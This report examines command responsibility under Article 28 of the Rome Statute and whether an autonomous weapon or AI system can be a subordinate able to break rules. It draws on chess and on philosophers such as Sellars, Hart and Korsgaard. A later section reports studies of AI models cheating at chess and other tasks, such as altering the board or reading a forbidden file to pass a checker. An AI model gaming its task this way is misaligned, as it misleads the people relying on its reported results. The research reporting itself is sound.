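# Must a subordinate be able to break rules? Discretion, autonomous systems and command responsibility

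## Command responsibility and the claim that a subordinate must be able to break rules

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that lets courts punish military commanders for crimes their subordinates commit. Roughly, a commander is liable if he or she controlled the people who committed the crimes, knew or should have known what they were doing, and did not do what he or she could to stop or punish them. The commander need not have ordered the crimes, wanted them or been nearby. Lawyers also call the doctrine superior responsibility, since it covers civilian leaders as well as officers. The doctrine developed around human armies, but states are now developing autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Some lawyers have proposed that such a weapon could itself be a commander's subordinate.

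If a private shoots a prisoner who has surrendered, and his captain had heard that men in the company were killing prisoners but did nothing, a court can convict the captain as the private's superior, although he gave no order and fired no shot. If a missile that the company launched at an ammunition store hits a hospital, investigators will want to know who picked the target, what the crew knew about the building next door, and whether the guidance failed or someone skipped a check. They will not ask about the missile what a court would ask about the private, which is whether the captain kept him under discipline and reported him for trial.

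A missile is not a person, but this doesn't explain which feature of persons a subordinate must have for command responsibility to apply. One answer is the ability to break rules. A private who kills prisoners breaks a rule he could have kept, whereas a missile that hits a hospital has only landed in the wrong place. On this view, which this report calls the rule-breaking condition, a commander can answer for something as a subordinate only if it can break a rule. Whether some human is responsible for what a machine did is a separate question, which the condition does not settle. People often confuse the two, usually because they worry that nobody will answer for the hospital if the missile is not a subordinate.

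### The elements of command responsibility

Most of the law on command responsibility is in two treaties. The first is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Under Article 86, the fact that a subordinate committed a breach does not free superiors from responsibility. The second is the Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which covers commanders in Article 28. The wording differs, partly because the Protocol is addressed to states and the Statute to individuals, but Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds the same three elements in every version.

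Command responsibility requires a superior and a subordinate. The Protocol refers to members of the armed forces under a commander's command and "other persons under their control"; the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates". According to *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a 2014 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda looked for effective control, meaning a material ability to prevent and punish criminal conduct. Formal rank is not decisive, since a warlord with no commission can have effective control and a general whose troops no longer obey may lack it. The ICRC counts as a commander anyone responsible for subordinates, down to a non-commissioned soldier in charge of a few others.

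The superior must also have known of the crimes or been at fault for not knowing. Under the Protocol, it is enough that he had information that should have led him to conclude that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if he "should have known" in the circumstances. Prosecutors must prove more against a civilian superior, namely that he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

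Finally, the commander must have failed to act. The Protocol requires him to take all feasible measures within his power, and the Rome Statute requires all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities who can investigate and prosecute. Lawyers do not regard this as strict liability, as the ICRC stresses, because a commander who did what was in his power has committed no offence even if the crimes continued. There is some disagreement about whether his failure must have caused the crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes that occur "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, read this as requiring a causal link, though the earlier tribunals did not insist on a direct one.

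Command responsibility differs from liability for ordering or committing a crime. If the captain tells the private to shoot the prisoner, the captain is liable under Article 25 of the Rome Statute for ordering the killing. If he shoots the prisoner himself, or uses somebody else as his instrument, he is liable as a perpetrator. In these cases prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge, the default requirement under Article 30. They can establish command responsibility with less proof of the commander's mental state, which is much of its appeal in cases involving machines. Buchan and Tsagourias turn to it because a commander who releases a weapon that makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment may neither intend a war crime nor know that one will follow.

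The two articles differ in wording in a way that bears on the missile. Article 25 covers a person who commits a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The drafters evidently had blameless human instruments in mind there, but they included no such phrase in Article 28, which deals with superiors. An omission is limited evidence, but this one suggests that a superior's liability under Article 28 depends on the subordinate's crime in a way that a perpetrator's liability under Article 25 need not.

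### From Yamashita to Bemba

The modern doctrine of command responsibility starts with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, an American general appointed a military commission of five Army officers to try him on the charge that he had failed to control his troops and so permitted them to commit atrocities against civilians and prisoners of war. The commission sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, and he was hanged on 23 February 1946.

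In between, Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the United States Supreme Court, objecting that the charge did not accuse him of committing or directing the atrocities. The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* reproduces the Court's answer that the gist of the charge was a breach of his own duty as an army commander to control his men. The Court held that the law of war imposed this duty. The justices would not review whether he had taken adequate measures; Citizendium's *In re Yamashita* quotes the majority leaving that to the officers of the commission. Critics have long complained that nobody clearly proved he knew of the crimes, and the later treaties treat knowledge more carefully than the charge against him did.

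States wrote the doctrine into Additional Protocol I in 1977, and it went into the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals in the 1990s and then into the Rome Statute. Judges were unsure what exactly a commander is guilty of. In *Halilović* (2005), a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that he is guilty of his own omission, weighed against the gravity of his subordinates' crimes, and not as though he had committed them himself. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer that view as fairer to commanders. Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges now hold the superior responsible for the subordinate's crime itself. Both views require a crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish, so the choice between them matters less here. Even the *Halilović* judges held the commander responsible "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates".

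The ICC's leading case concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In March 2016 a trial chamber convicted him under Article 28. The judges listed signs of effective control, and lawyers still use the list. The signs include the power to issue orders and see that troops follow them, move or withdraw units, promote, remove or discipline fighters, open investigations, and control money, weapons and communications. The judges also listed signs that control is missing, such as troops disregarding their commander's orders.

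In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had erred in assessing whether he had taken all necessary and reasonable measures, in particular by giving too little weight to the difficulties of a commander whose troops were in another country. It also held that part of the conviction went beyond the charges. Writers on autonomous weapons still argue from the trial judgment's list because the acquittal was not based on who counted as his subordinate.

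### Responsible command

The criminal doctrine has an older military idea behind it, which lawyers call responsible command. Under the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, a force could fight lawfully only if it was led by a person responsible for his subordinates. Corn (2015), a law professor and former US Army lawyer, argues in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command* that this means more than getting soldiers to obey. Corn points to the Japanese troops who took Nanking and the German units that murdered prisoners, who could pass for model soldiers if obedience were the only test. A responsible commander has to produce soldiers who will risk their lives to carry out orders and who are also committed to the legal limits on their conduct.

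Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. They must also make sure that members of the armed forces under their command "are aware of their obligations". It is hard to see what that last duty could mean for a missile. A weapon can be programmed to behave lawfully and tested until people trust it, but neither step makes it aware that it has obligations. This is probably the best support in the treaty text for the claim that a subordinate must be able to break rules, but it is indirect, because a duty to instruct soldiers does not define what a subordinate is.

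Corn also gives some support to the opposite view. In a chapter on the law of new weapons in *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) describes soldiers as autonomous weapon systems of a kind, because they reason for themselves in combat and no training can guarantee what they will do. He thinks the law accepts them because it presumes that responsible command will shape their judgment. He would accept a machine on similar terms, once somebody could validate that it complied with the law about as reliably as a soldier does, or better. On that approach, a machine that could not break the rules would be highly desirable. But Corn is asking when a state may field a weapon, and a weapon can be lawful to field without being anyone's subordinate, as his example of the Phalanx shows. This shipboard gun, which shoots down incoming missiles automatically, cannot tell a civilian object from a military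 one. Navies use it anyway because at sea, against fast low-flying missiles, it will rarely have to.

### What "able to break a rule" can mean

The phrase covers several different abilities, and the rule-breaking condition is trivial on one reading and very demanding on another.

In the weakest sense, called non-conformity, a thing breaks a rule when its behaviour does not match the rule. The missile's impact does not conform to the ban on attacking hospitals, just as a boulder that rolls through a red light does not conform to the traffic code. If non-conformity were enough to meet the condition, every weapon that can go astray would meet it.

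Disobedience means not doing what an order says, and it may be unlawful, lawful or required. A sentry who leaves his post without permission disobeys unlawfully. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners must disobey, because the order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality is obvious to an ordinary soldier. If he shoots them, he has obeyed his officer and broken the law. So the ability to disobey is not the same as the ability to break the rules of war, though human soldiers have both. Buchan and Tsagourias, who defend the idea of a weapon as a subordinate, deny that the autonomous cyber weapons they discuss disobey when they depart from instructions. Such a weapon, they write, executes the order differently because it processes the information differently. They have a reason to insist on this, because in *Bemba* disregard for orders counted as evidence *against* effective control.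 A commander whose troops habitually ignore him may not be their superior in the legal sense. The rule-breaking condition must therefore require only the capacity to break rules, and a subordinate who never breaks them is still a subordinate.

An agent violates a rule when it fails to conform to a rule that binds it and that it is able to follow as a guide. The private did this when he shot the prisoner. Whether an agent can violate a rule therefore depends on what being guided by a rule involves, a philosophical question that arises even for a chess program that never makes an illegal move. Current law is fairly clear about whom the rules bind. Spadaro quotes the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, in which the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on the weapons themselves.

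A violation may still be blameless. Under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a crime because of a threat of imminent death can escape criminal responsibility if he acts reasonably to avoid the threat and does not intend a greater harm than the one he is avoiding. He understood the rule and broke it, but he has an excuse, so the law does not blame him for the wrongful act. The same article covers a person whose mental illness destroys the "capacity to control his or her conduct to conform to the requirements of law". It is less clear whether he is a violator with an excuse or has lost the ability to be guided by the rule, in which case his act is closer to non-conformity. If the rule-breaking condition required *blameworthy* violation, a commander could escape liability as a superior by sending out men he knew to be deranged, which seems a bad result. The condition is more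 defensible if it requires only the ability to violate a rule.

When people say that soldiers have judgment and machines do not, they also tend to have discretion in mind. A sniper with a lawful target in his sights may decide to let the man go, though he would break no rule by shooting or by holding his fire. He exercises discretion, in this case by declining to do something he is permitted to do. An agent might have this ability without being able to violate any rule, if its makers had somehow closed off every unlawful option and left it to choose among the rest. A soldier whose orders leave him no discretion can still violate the law.

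### The argument

With violation as the relevant sense, the case against treating a machine as a subordinate runs as follows.

1. A commander answers as a superior only for crimes that subordinates under his or her effective control commit or are about to commit.
2. Only an agent that is able to comply with a rule or to violate it can commit a crime.
3. Present machines are not agents of that kind.
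4. So no commander answers as a superior for what a present machine does.

The first premise is a legal one, based on the text of Article 28 and on the judgments, and states could change it by amending the treaty. The Protocol is slightly looser, since Article 86 refers to a "breach", which can be less than a crime, but a subordinate must still commit it. Lawyers disagree about how complete the underlying crime has to be. A crime ordinarily consists of outward conduct (the *actus reus*) and a state of mind (the *mens rea*). Buchan and Tsagourias think the conduct alone is enough for command responsibility, but Spadaro rejects this view.

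The second premise is partly legal and partly philosophical. Legally, the ICC can try only natural persons, and its crimes require intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. Legislatures can change rules like these. Some countries already convict corporations, and a parliament could in principle declare a machine a legal person. The philosophical part is the reason behind the rules. Spadaro cites a principle of German criminal law that an actor can be blamed only if it could have chosen between doing right and doing wrong, and no statute could give a missile that ability.

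The third premise is also philosophical, but it depends partly on a factual question about what particular machines can do. It is easy to grant for a missile but harder to assess for software that takes instructions in ordinary language and can state the rule it has just failed to follow. The premise includes the word "present" because the answer may change.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrow. It does not depend on showing that the machine is outside the chain of command. The captain can still be liable for his own act of ordering or launching the missile strike. Spadaro points out that the doctrine also applies as usual when a human operator commits a crime with an autonomous weapon, because the operator is the subordinate, and a commander who knew and did nothing answers for the operator's crime.

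## A chess program and a chess player: what breaking a rule requires

The argument's second and third premises both depend on what it takes to break a rule, and this is easier to work out for chess than for war. Chess has short rules that hardly anyone disputes, and three very different kinds of player now use them.

A chess engine such as Stockfish only plays chess, and plays it much better than any human. Its code produces only legal moves. A human player usually makes legal moves too, but he can nudge a pawn while his opponent is away from the board, or look up the best move on a phone in the toilet. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) describes cheating with engines as a major problem that reaches the highest levels of chess. In the paper's simulated games between engines, a side that cheated on one well-chosen move scored 0.71 on average, against 0.51 without cheating.

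The third player is a general AI model, which can also draft letters and write code. When someone connects it to a chessboard and tells it to win, it sometimes alters the recorded position instead of finding a better move.

If the engine and the human both play an honest game, their score sheets could be identical. Yet only the human seems to have kept the rules when he could have broken them. It is harder to say whether this is true of the AI model.

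### Conforming to a rule and following one

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished merely conforming to a rule from obeying it. To obey a rule, an agent must have some grasp of it and intend to do what it requires. A toddler who happens to slide a bishop along a diagonal conforms to a rule of chess without knowing the rule.

Sellars also described behaviour that falls between these two. A bee's dance fits a complicated pattern because natural selection favoured bees whose dances led others to food. Each wiggle occurs because of its place in the pattern, although no bee has the pattern in mind. Sellars called such behaviour pattern-governed, and Stockfish's moves are much like it. They are legal because programmers who knew the rules wrote code that discards any move that would leave the king in check. The programmers were obeying the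 rules when they wrote it, but it doesn't follow that the program obeys them.

In "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), Sellars separated rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. His examples of the second kind include the rule that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock has no duty to chime, but somebody may have a duty to make sure it does. A targeting system that ought never to select a hospital seems to be like the clock, in that the duty falls on the people who build, test and launch it.

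Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to hesitate before saying that Stockfish follows the rules better than any human because it never breaks them. Wittgenstein pointed out that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, since otherwise whatever seemed right to a person would be right. He imagined a pupil who has learned to add two, reaches 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is going on in the same way. Some interpretation of the rule will fit whatever the pupil writes, but he is still wrong, because adding is an established practice in which people teach and correct each other. Wittgenstein counted playing chess among such customs.

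Suppose a bug lets Stockfish castle out of check. The program is still running its code, and the move is illegal only by the standard that players and programmers share. Wittgenstein also warned against talking about machines as if their parts could never bend or melt. Stockfish cannot make an illegal move if it works as designed, but a computer with corrupted memory might output one. That would be non-conformity, like the missile's impact on the hospital. But Wittgenstein's remarks do not show that machines are unable to follow rules, because we would not find anything inside a human player that fixes what the rule requires in every future case either.

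The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used chess to explain what he called the internal point of view. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he observed that chess players not only share a habit of moving the queen in the same way but also treat that way of moving it as a standard, criticise anyone who departs from it and accept such criticism as justified. An outside observer could record the habit and miss all this, as someone might learn to predict that traffic stops at a red light without realising that drivers take the light as a reason to stop.

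Stockfish follows the rules of chess but does not criticize violations of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test position with a white pawn on the first rank, where no white pawn can ever be. Stockfish scored White as ahead by the equivalent of about five pawns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, rejected the position as illegal and identified the pawn. Four other general models returned a score without objecting, but the researchers had asked for one, so this may be weak evidence of what those models could detect. Evidently, a program can play legally without being able to notice that someone has tampered with the board.

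Hart thought a rule could bind people who do not take the internal point of view, such as those who obey the law only because they fear punishment. The player with the phone may think the rule against engines is silly, but he hides the phone and would understand the accusation if the arbiter found it. To violate a rule, an agent probably needs to be able to treat it as a standard, whether or not it accepts the standard.

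### The error constraint

The idea that rules are only for those who can break them goes back at least to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a holy will, such as God's, which necessarily wills what reason requires. He argued that no imperatives apply to such a will, because "ought" expresses how reason constrains a will that might do otherwise. Kant still thought that the moral law holds for a holy will, but that such a will does not experience the law as a constraint.

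The chess program Stockfish cannot break the rules because illegal moves never get onto the list of moves it considers. A weapon with every unlawful option removed would resemble it. Both differ from a holy will, which cannot stray because it understands the law and wants nothing contrary to it.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argued that a theory of reason must allow for the possibility of error. In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), she criticized the view that reason only requires us to take the means to our ends, where a person's ends are whatever he actually pursues. She imagined Howard, who needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses them because he dreads needles. On this view, Howard's refusal just shows that he cares more about avoiding needles than about living longer. He has made no error, and nobody else could make one either, because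 any apparent failure to take the means would count as a change of ends. Korsgaard concluded that a requirement nobody could violate would not be a requirement at all. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, quotes her as writing that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong".

In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, the philosopher Lavin (2004) used the term "error constraint" for the general claim that an agent is subject to a principle only if the agent could violate it. Lavin showed that "could" has several readings here, which Fix sets out as follows.

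- On the logical reading, there only has to be some kind of action that would violate the principle if the agent did it. Moving a bishop along a rank would violate the rules of chess, so even Stockfish passes, if it counts as an agent. This reading excludes only empty principles such as "castle or don't castle".
- On the weak imperatival reading, the agent must also be able to do the violating action, and it doesn't matter why the agent does it. A beginner who has misremembered how pawns capture can violate the rules in this sense.
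- On the strong imperatival reading, the agent must be able to violate the principle through a genuinely practical error, one that does not derive from a mistake in working out the facts. A player who knows that his king is in check and deliberately plays on as if it weren't has made an error of this kind.

General AI models often make illegal chess moves by mistake, as beginners do. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten general models played one another at chess, with 40 games per pair. Each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it proposed an illegal move, the software told it only that the move was invalid, and after four failures on a turn it lost the game. The weaker models needed more retries as games went on. Some retries were for badly written moves rather than illegal ones, but a model that loses track of its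 knight and tries to move it somewhere impossible is making much the same mistake as a beginner. Such a mistake is not evidence that the model can knowingly break a rule.

Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Suppose a soldier shoots a man who has surrendered, sincerely believing that the man is still fighting. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, this mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the soldier lacked the mental state that the crime requires. An agent capable only of mistakes like this could kill many people without committing any crime that requires intent and knowledge. So for such crimes, the argument about command responsibility requires an agent that can violate rules in the strong sense, and Lavin's doubts are mainly about the strong reading.

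Lavin has two main objections to the strong reading. First, he agrees with Korsgaard that being an agent partly consists in being able to follow certain principles, and that this ability commits the agent to following them. But if being an agent consisted just as much in being able to violate them, he argues, it would no longer be clear why an agent is committed to following them rather than violating them. Second, he thinks a person could in principle develop a will that produces only right actions, and not by luck. On the strong reading, the principles would stop applying to her once she had fully mastered them, which seems backwards. Lavin therefore prefers the logical reading.

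Fix tries to keep a strong version of the constraint by denying that breaking a principle is an ability comparable to following it. Gilbert Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that being able to spell is a competence, while being able to misspell is only a liability that comes with it. Similarly, only something that can walk can trip, but tripping is a failure in walking, not a second skill. So Fix rewords the constraint so that a principle applies to my action only if a basic error, one that does not derive from another error, can happen in it. Even someone who had perfected her agency could still fail because the world might interfere, as when a freak wave flattens the best-planned sandcastle.

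This seems right about tripping and misspelling, but Fix sets aside intentional violation, and the cheat with the phone and the soldier who shoots a prisoner both act intentionally. Fix also holds that only organisms have capacities. If so, the third premise is true of every machine that anyone will ever build, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a definition. Fix's test for a capacity is whether an organism can exercise it well or badly. Without the word "organism", Stockfish would seem to pass, since some versions play better than others.

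Lavin's doubts weaken the argument about command responsibility less than they might seem to, because they concern what it takes to be subject to a principle, while the second premise concerns what it takes to commit a crime. A perfect agent commits no crimes, so a captain whose soldiers were unable to do wrong would never face a charge under Article 28. But it would be odd to conclude that these soldiers were not his subordinates, since he commands them and they understand the law they obey. Such soldiers, if possible, give us reason to doubt the rule-breaking condition as a definition of "subordinate", even if the condition is right about when a commander can be liable.

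*Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Michigan, rejects two common justifications for the constraint, one based on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules and the other on the moral importance of having alternatives. It instead bases the constraint in ethics on what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If this is correct, the constraint is closely tied to blame, which a player does not seriously direct at Stockfish even if he swears at it when he loses.

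### Whether "could violate" requires free will

Human brains may be deterministic, and courts convict people without first settling whether they are. This counts against the argument some people make that a machine can never violate a rule because its code and inputs determine what it will do.

Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. In his main example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black. Similarly, a chess player who decides on his own to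 look up a move on his phone during a game has cheated, even if someone like Black would otherwise have made him do it.

Frankfurt's example concerns someone who could not have avoided an action. The rule-breaking condition raises the reverse problem, of someone who keeps a rule and perhaps could not have broken it. For example, chess websites reject illegal moves, so a player cannot move his king into check. He may still know the rule and follow it, and he would be capable of breaking it on a physical board. So "could violate" should refer to the agent's own capacities, not to what the surroundings allow. Likewise, a soldier whose rifle has jammed is just as capable of understanding and defying the rule against shooting prisoners.

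Frankfurt's example remains controversial. David Widerker and Robert Kane have asked how Black can know in advance what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. Otherwise, Jones could still have decided differently after Black read the sign. Someone convinced by this objection may want to keep the requirement that a wrongdoer could have done otherwise, and will then need to know whether a deterministic system can meet it.

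Compatibilists believe that it can. G. E. Moore suggested in *Ethics* (1912) that to say a person could have acted otherwise may just mean that he would have if he had so chosen. Keith Lehrer objected that a man with a pathological dread of red sweets would take one if he chose to, but is unable to choose to. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked instead whether the process that produced an action is responsive to reasons, meaning roughly that a person using it would recognise good reasons to act differently and, in at least some cases, act on them. Frankfurt's Jones meets this standard, because the process that actually led him to act was his own ordinary deliberation. The standard can be met even if determinism is true.

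Daniel Dennett, in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), applied compatibilism to chess programs. He imagined two of them playing each other on a deterministic computer and asked whether one that lost could have castled. Dennett thought the answer depends on what the program does in slightly different situations. If it castles in some of them, there is a good sense in which it could have castled, even though it would make the same move again in exactly the same state.

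By that standard, Stockfish could often have castled when it made another move. It could not have castled out of check, because that move is not on its list of legal moves in any position. So a deterministic program can have real options among legal moves and still be unable to break the rules. Making Stockfish less predictable, by having it choose among its legal moves at random, would not change this. General AI models are different because they have no closed list of permitted actions, so people have to test them to find out whether they act against a rule.

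### AI models told to win at chess

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), by Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish of the AI safety group Palisade Research, reports the best-known chess test of this kind. According to TIME, the researchers told seven AI models to beat Stockfish, which none of them could realistically do by playing chess. Each model could reason in a text scratchpad before moving. The researchers ran hundreds of trials per model between 10 January and 13 February 2025 and counted how often each model tried to get around the game instead of playing it.

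OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, and the newer OpenAI models o1 and o3-mini did not hack the game. Ladish told TIME that the figures are approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. In preliminary tests o1-preview had higher rates, but the researchers left those results out after the rates fell. Heavy public demand for R1 limited how long it could reason in each trial.

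Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports the researchers' view that these models can recognise rules and deliberately bypass them. o1-preview's scratchpad offers some support for this. In one losing game, the model wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This at least distinguishes the instruction from the rules. But it also suggests that the model may have taken the instruction literally and concluded that the rules of chess were not binding in this exercise. A human programmer given the same instruction might wonder whether he was meant to play chess or find a trick.

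Later work suggests that the prompt's wording makes a large difference. Dean Valentine tested 2026 models on a variant of the chess task, with a prompt about beating the best chess algorithms. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated that test but changed one sentence to ask the model to show its chess ability with other players, and cheating fell sharply. Some of the apparent cheating in the original version was therefore probably confusion about what the user wanted. It also seems that a model's behaviour can depend on whether its instructions imply that the ordinary rules apply, and such sensitivity is part of being guided by a rule.

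Phan and colleagues also built their own chess and Go tests, which are not replications of the 2025 experiment. A model starts from a favourable position against another model and comes across a way to consult a game engine. Using it counts as cheating, as it would for a human. Across nine current AI agents, the cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 25% and GPT-6 Sol at 82%. The agents started from good positions, so facing certain defeat cannot explain the cheating.

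Telling a model not to cheat helps, but it isn't reliable. Across the wider benchmark, which also covers tasks such as mathematics and protein design, Phan and colleagues found that explicit reminders could reduce cheating substantially without eliminating it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after a reminder to do its own work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) dismisses the 2025 chess setting as a toy but reports a similar result in eight settings of its own. Every frontier model tested exploited flaws in its task in most of these settings, and explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not end it. However, the paper counts any high-scoring action that users or developers did not intend, which can include actions that break no rule.

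The clearest example of a model acting against a rule it had stated comes from one of the protein-design tasks. The instructions asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checker rejected seven designs, the model found a file of a colleague's work. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not look at the file, because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, but its next action was to read the file.

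If a human had done this, people would call it weakness of will, and it would be a practical error of the kind that the strong reading requires. The model does not appear to have been mistaken about whose file it was or what opening it would amount to. Still, this is a single case, and the record is a summary of the model's reasoning. The sentence about not looking may have had no influence on what the model did next, in which case the model stated a rule without being guided by it. Other results from the same benchmark also give some reason for caution. When Phan and colleagues replaced the software that connects Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to its tools with a general-purpose version, the model's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. It would be strange for a person's honesty to depend so heavily on a change like this, although people also behave worse in some settings than in others.

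### Four questions about a possible subordinate

These cases suggest four questions about anything that might count as a subordinate able to break rules.

1. Does it represent the rule? It needs some grasp of what the rule requires, as Sellars thought, and must not merely behave in a way that fits.
2. Can the rule guide it? Its grasp of the rule has to make a difference to what it does, including in cases that nobody prepared it for.
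3. Can it act against the rule? This means knowingly, since an agent that breaks rules only by misreading the facts would not commit crimes of intent. It does not require indeterminism, or surroundings in which the attempt would succeed.
4. Can reasons correct it? Someone should be able to explain to it why what it did was wrong, and the explanation should be able to change what it does next.

The fourth question, which comes from Hart's account of criticism among chess players, is the least secure of the four. A cheat who never reforms is still a cheat, so the question can only be whether the agent is able to respond to criticism. It is worth including because a commander's duty to instruct and discipline soldiers would make little sense if nothing he told them could affect their conduct.

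| | Chess engine | Human player | General AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the rule | Only as code that produces legal moves | Yes | It can often state the rule, and sometimes detects breaches |
| Can be guided by it | No, though its programmers were | Yes | To some extent, since clearer instructions reduce cheating |
| Can act against it | No, apart from faults | Yes | Apparently, in a few recorded cases |
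| Can be corrected by reasons | No, someone has to change the code | Yes, though he may ignore them | Sometimes, but reminders often fail |

The answers for the AI model are uncertain and differ between models, and perhaps between tasks. They come from software tests in which the rule was often an unstated expectation, although AI agents have since broken explicit instructions outside tests too. The answers for the chess engine are much firmer, and most weapons now in service are probably more like the engine.

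Whoever makes and enforces the rules decides whether a rule binds the agent, and none of the four questions settles this. A chess federation can ban a player who consults Stockfish during a game, but it has no procedure for banning Stockfish itself. If a faulty copy of Stockfish made illegal moves in a computer tournament, the organisers would raise the problem with the person who had entered it.

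## Child soldiers, excused soldiers and military dogs

Suppose a rebel commander hears that his unit of fourteen-year-olds has been shooting villagers. He does nothing, and the shootings continue. The International Criminal Court cannot try the children, because under Article 26 of the Rome Statute it has no jurisdiction over anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the alleged crime. If a commander were liable as a superior only for the crimes of fighters whom the court could convict, he could avoid that liability by recruiting children.

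The commander can probably still be held responsible. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, covers "crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court committed by forces" under a commander's control. "Jurisdiction" here most naturally refers to kinds of crime, such as war crimes and crimes against humanity, not to the people whom the Court may try. Article 26 does not declare the children innocent either. Rebecca Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) explains that the Statute leaves the prosecution of minors to states, whose minimum ages of criminal responsibility range from seven to sixteen. Courts in many countries could try these fighters for the same killings.

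The children must still have committed a crime, which generally requires intent and knowledge. Crootof suggests that children below a certain level of development may not understand their acts or the likely consequences well enough to act wilfully. This is plausible for a six-year-old, but a fourteen-year-old normally knows that the people in front of him are villagers and that bullets will kill them. Someone may have kidnapped, drugged or threatened him, and he probably deserves much less blame than an adult, but he can still have meant to kill.

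Some lawyers would set the minimum age for war crimes at fifteen, because Additional Protocol I sets that age for recruitment, and a child too young to fight seems too young to be guilty of fighting unlawfully. That would be a good reason not to try a fourteen-year-old, but it would not show that he is unable to form an intention.

The commander has also committed a separate war crime, since the Statute prohibits using children under fifteen to take an active part in hostilities. In 2012, the court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using child soldiers. Crootof infers that commanders who do this should "by extension" be liable for the children's unlawful acts too. She cites the chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, who announced in 2002 that he would indict recruiters and commanders instead of children. But a prosecutor's decision about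 whom to charge does not establish what they are guilty of. Using a child as a fighter is a crime even if the child hurts no one, so prosecutors need a further basis, such as Article 28, to hold the commander liable for the villagers' deaths.

### Justified and excused subordinates

Adult subordinates may have a defence, and many legal systems divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justification makes the act lawful. If a prisoner runs at a guard with a knife and the guard shoots him dead, the killing is intentional but justified as self-defence. An excuse removes the blame but leaves the act unlawful. For example, a soldier might shoot a farmer during a psychotic episode because voices order him to. He knows he is shooting a man and means to do it, but his illness may have destroyed his ability to control himself.

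Suppose his captain knew about the voices and sent him on patrol with a rifle anyway. Whether the captain is liable as a superior depends on how guilty the subordinate has to be, and Spadaro sets out two views. Guénaël Mettraux, in *The Law of Command Responsibility* (2009), holds that the subordinate must have committed an offence with all its elements, because the doctrine applies only where there is a crime. Chantal Meloni, in a 2010 book, distinguishes justifications from excuses. If the subordinate's act was justified, the superior is not liable either. If the subordinate merely has an excuse, the superior is still liable for failing to prevent the act or to submit the matter to the authorities, but not for failing to punish, since the subordinate does not deserve punishment. The captain must still report the act because the authorities, not he, have to decide whether the excuse is genuine.

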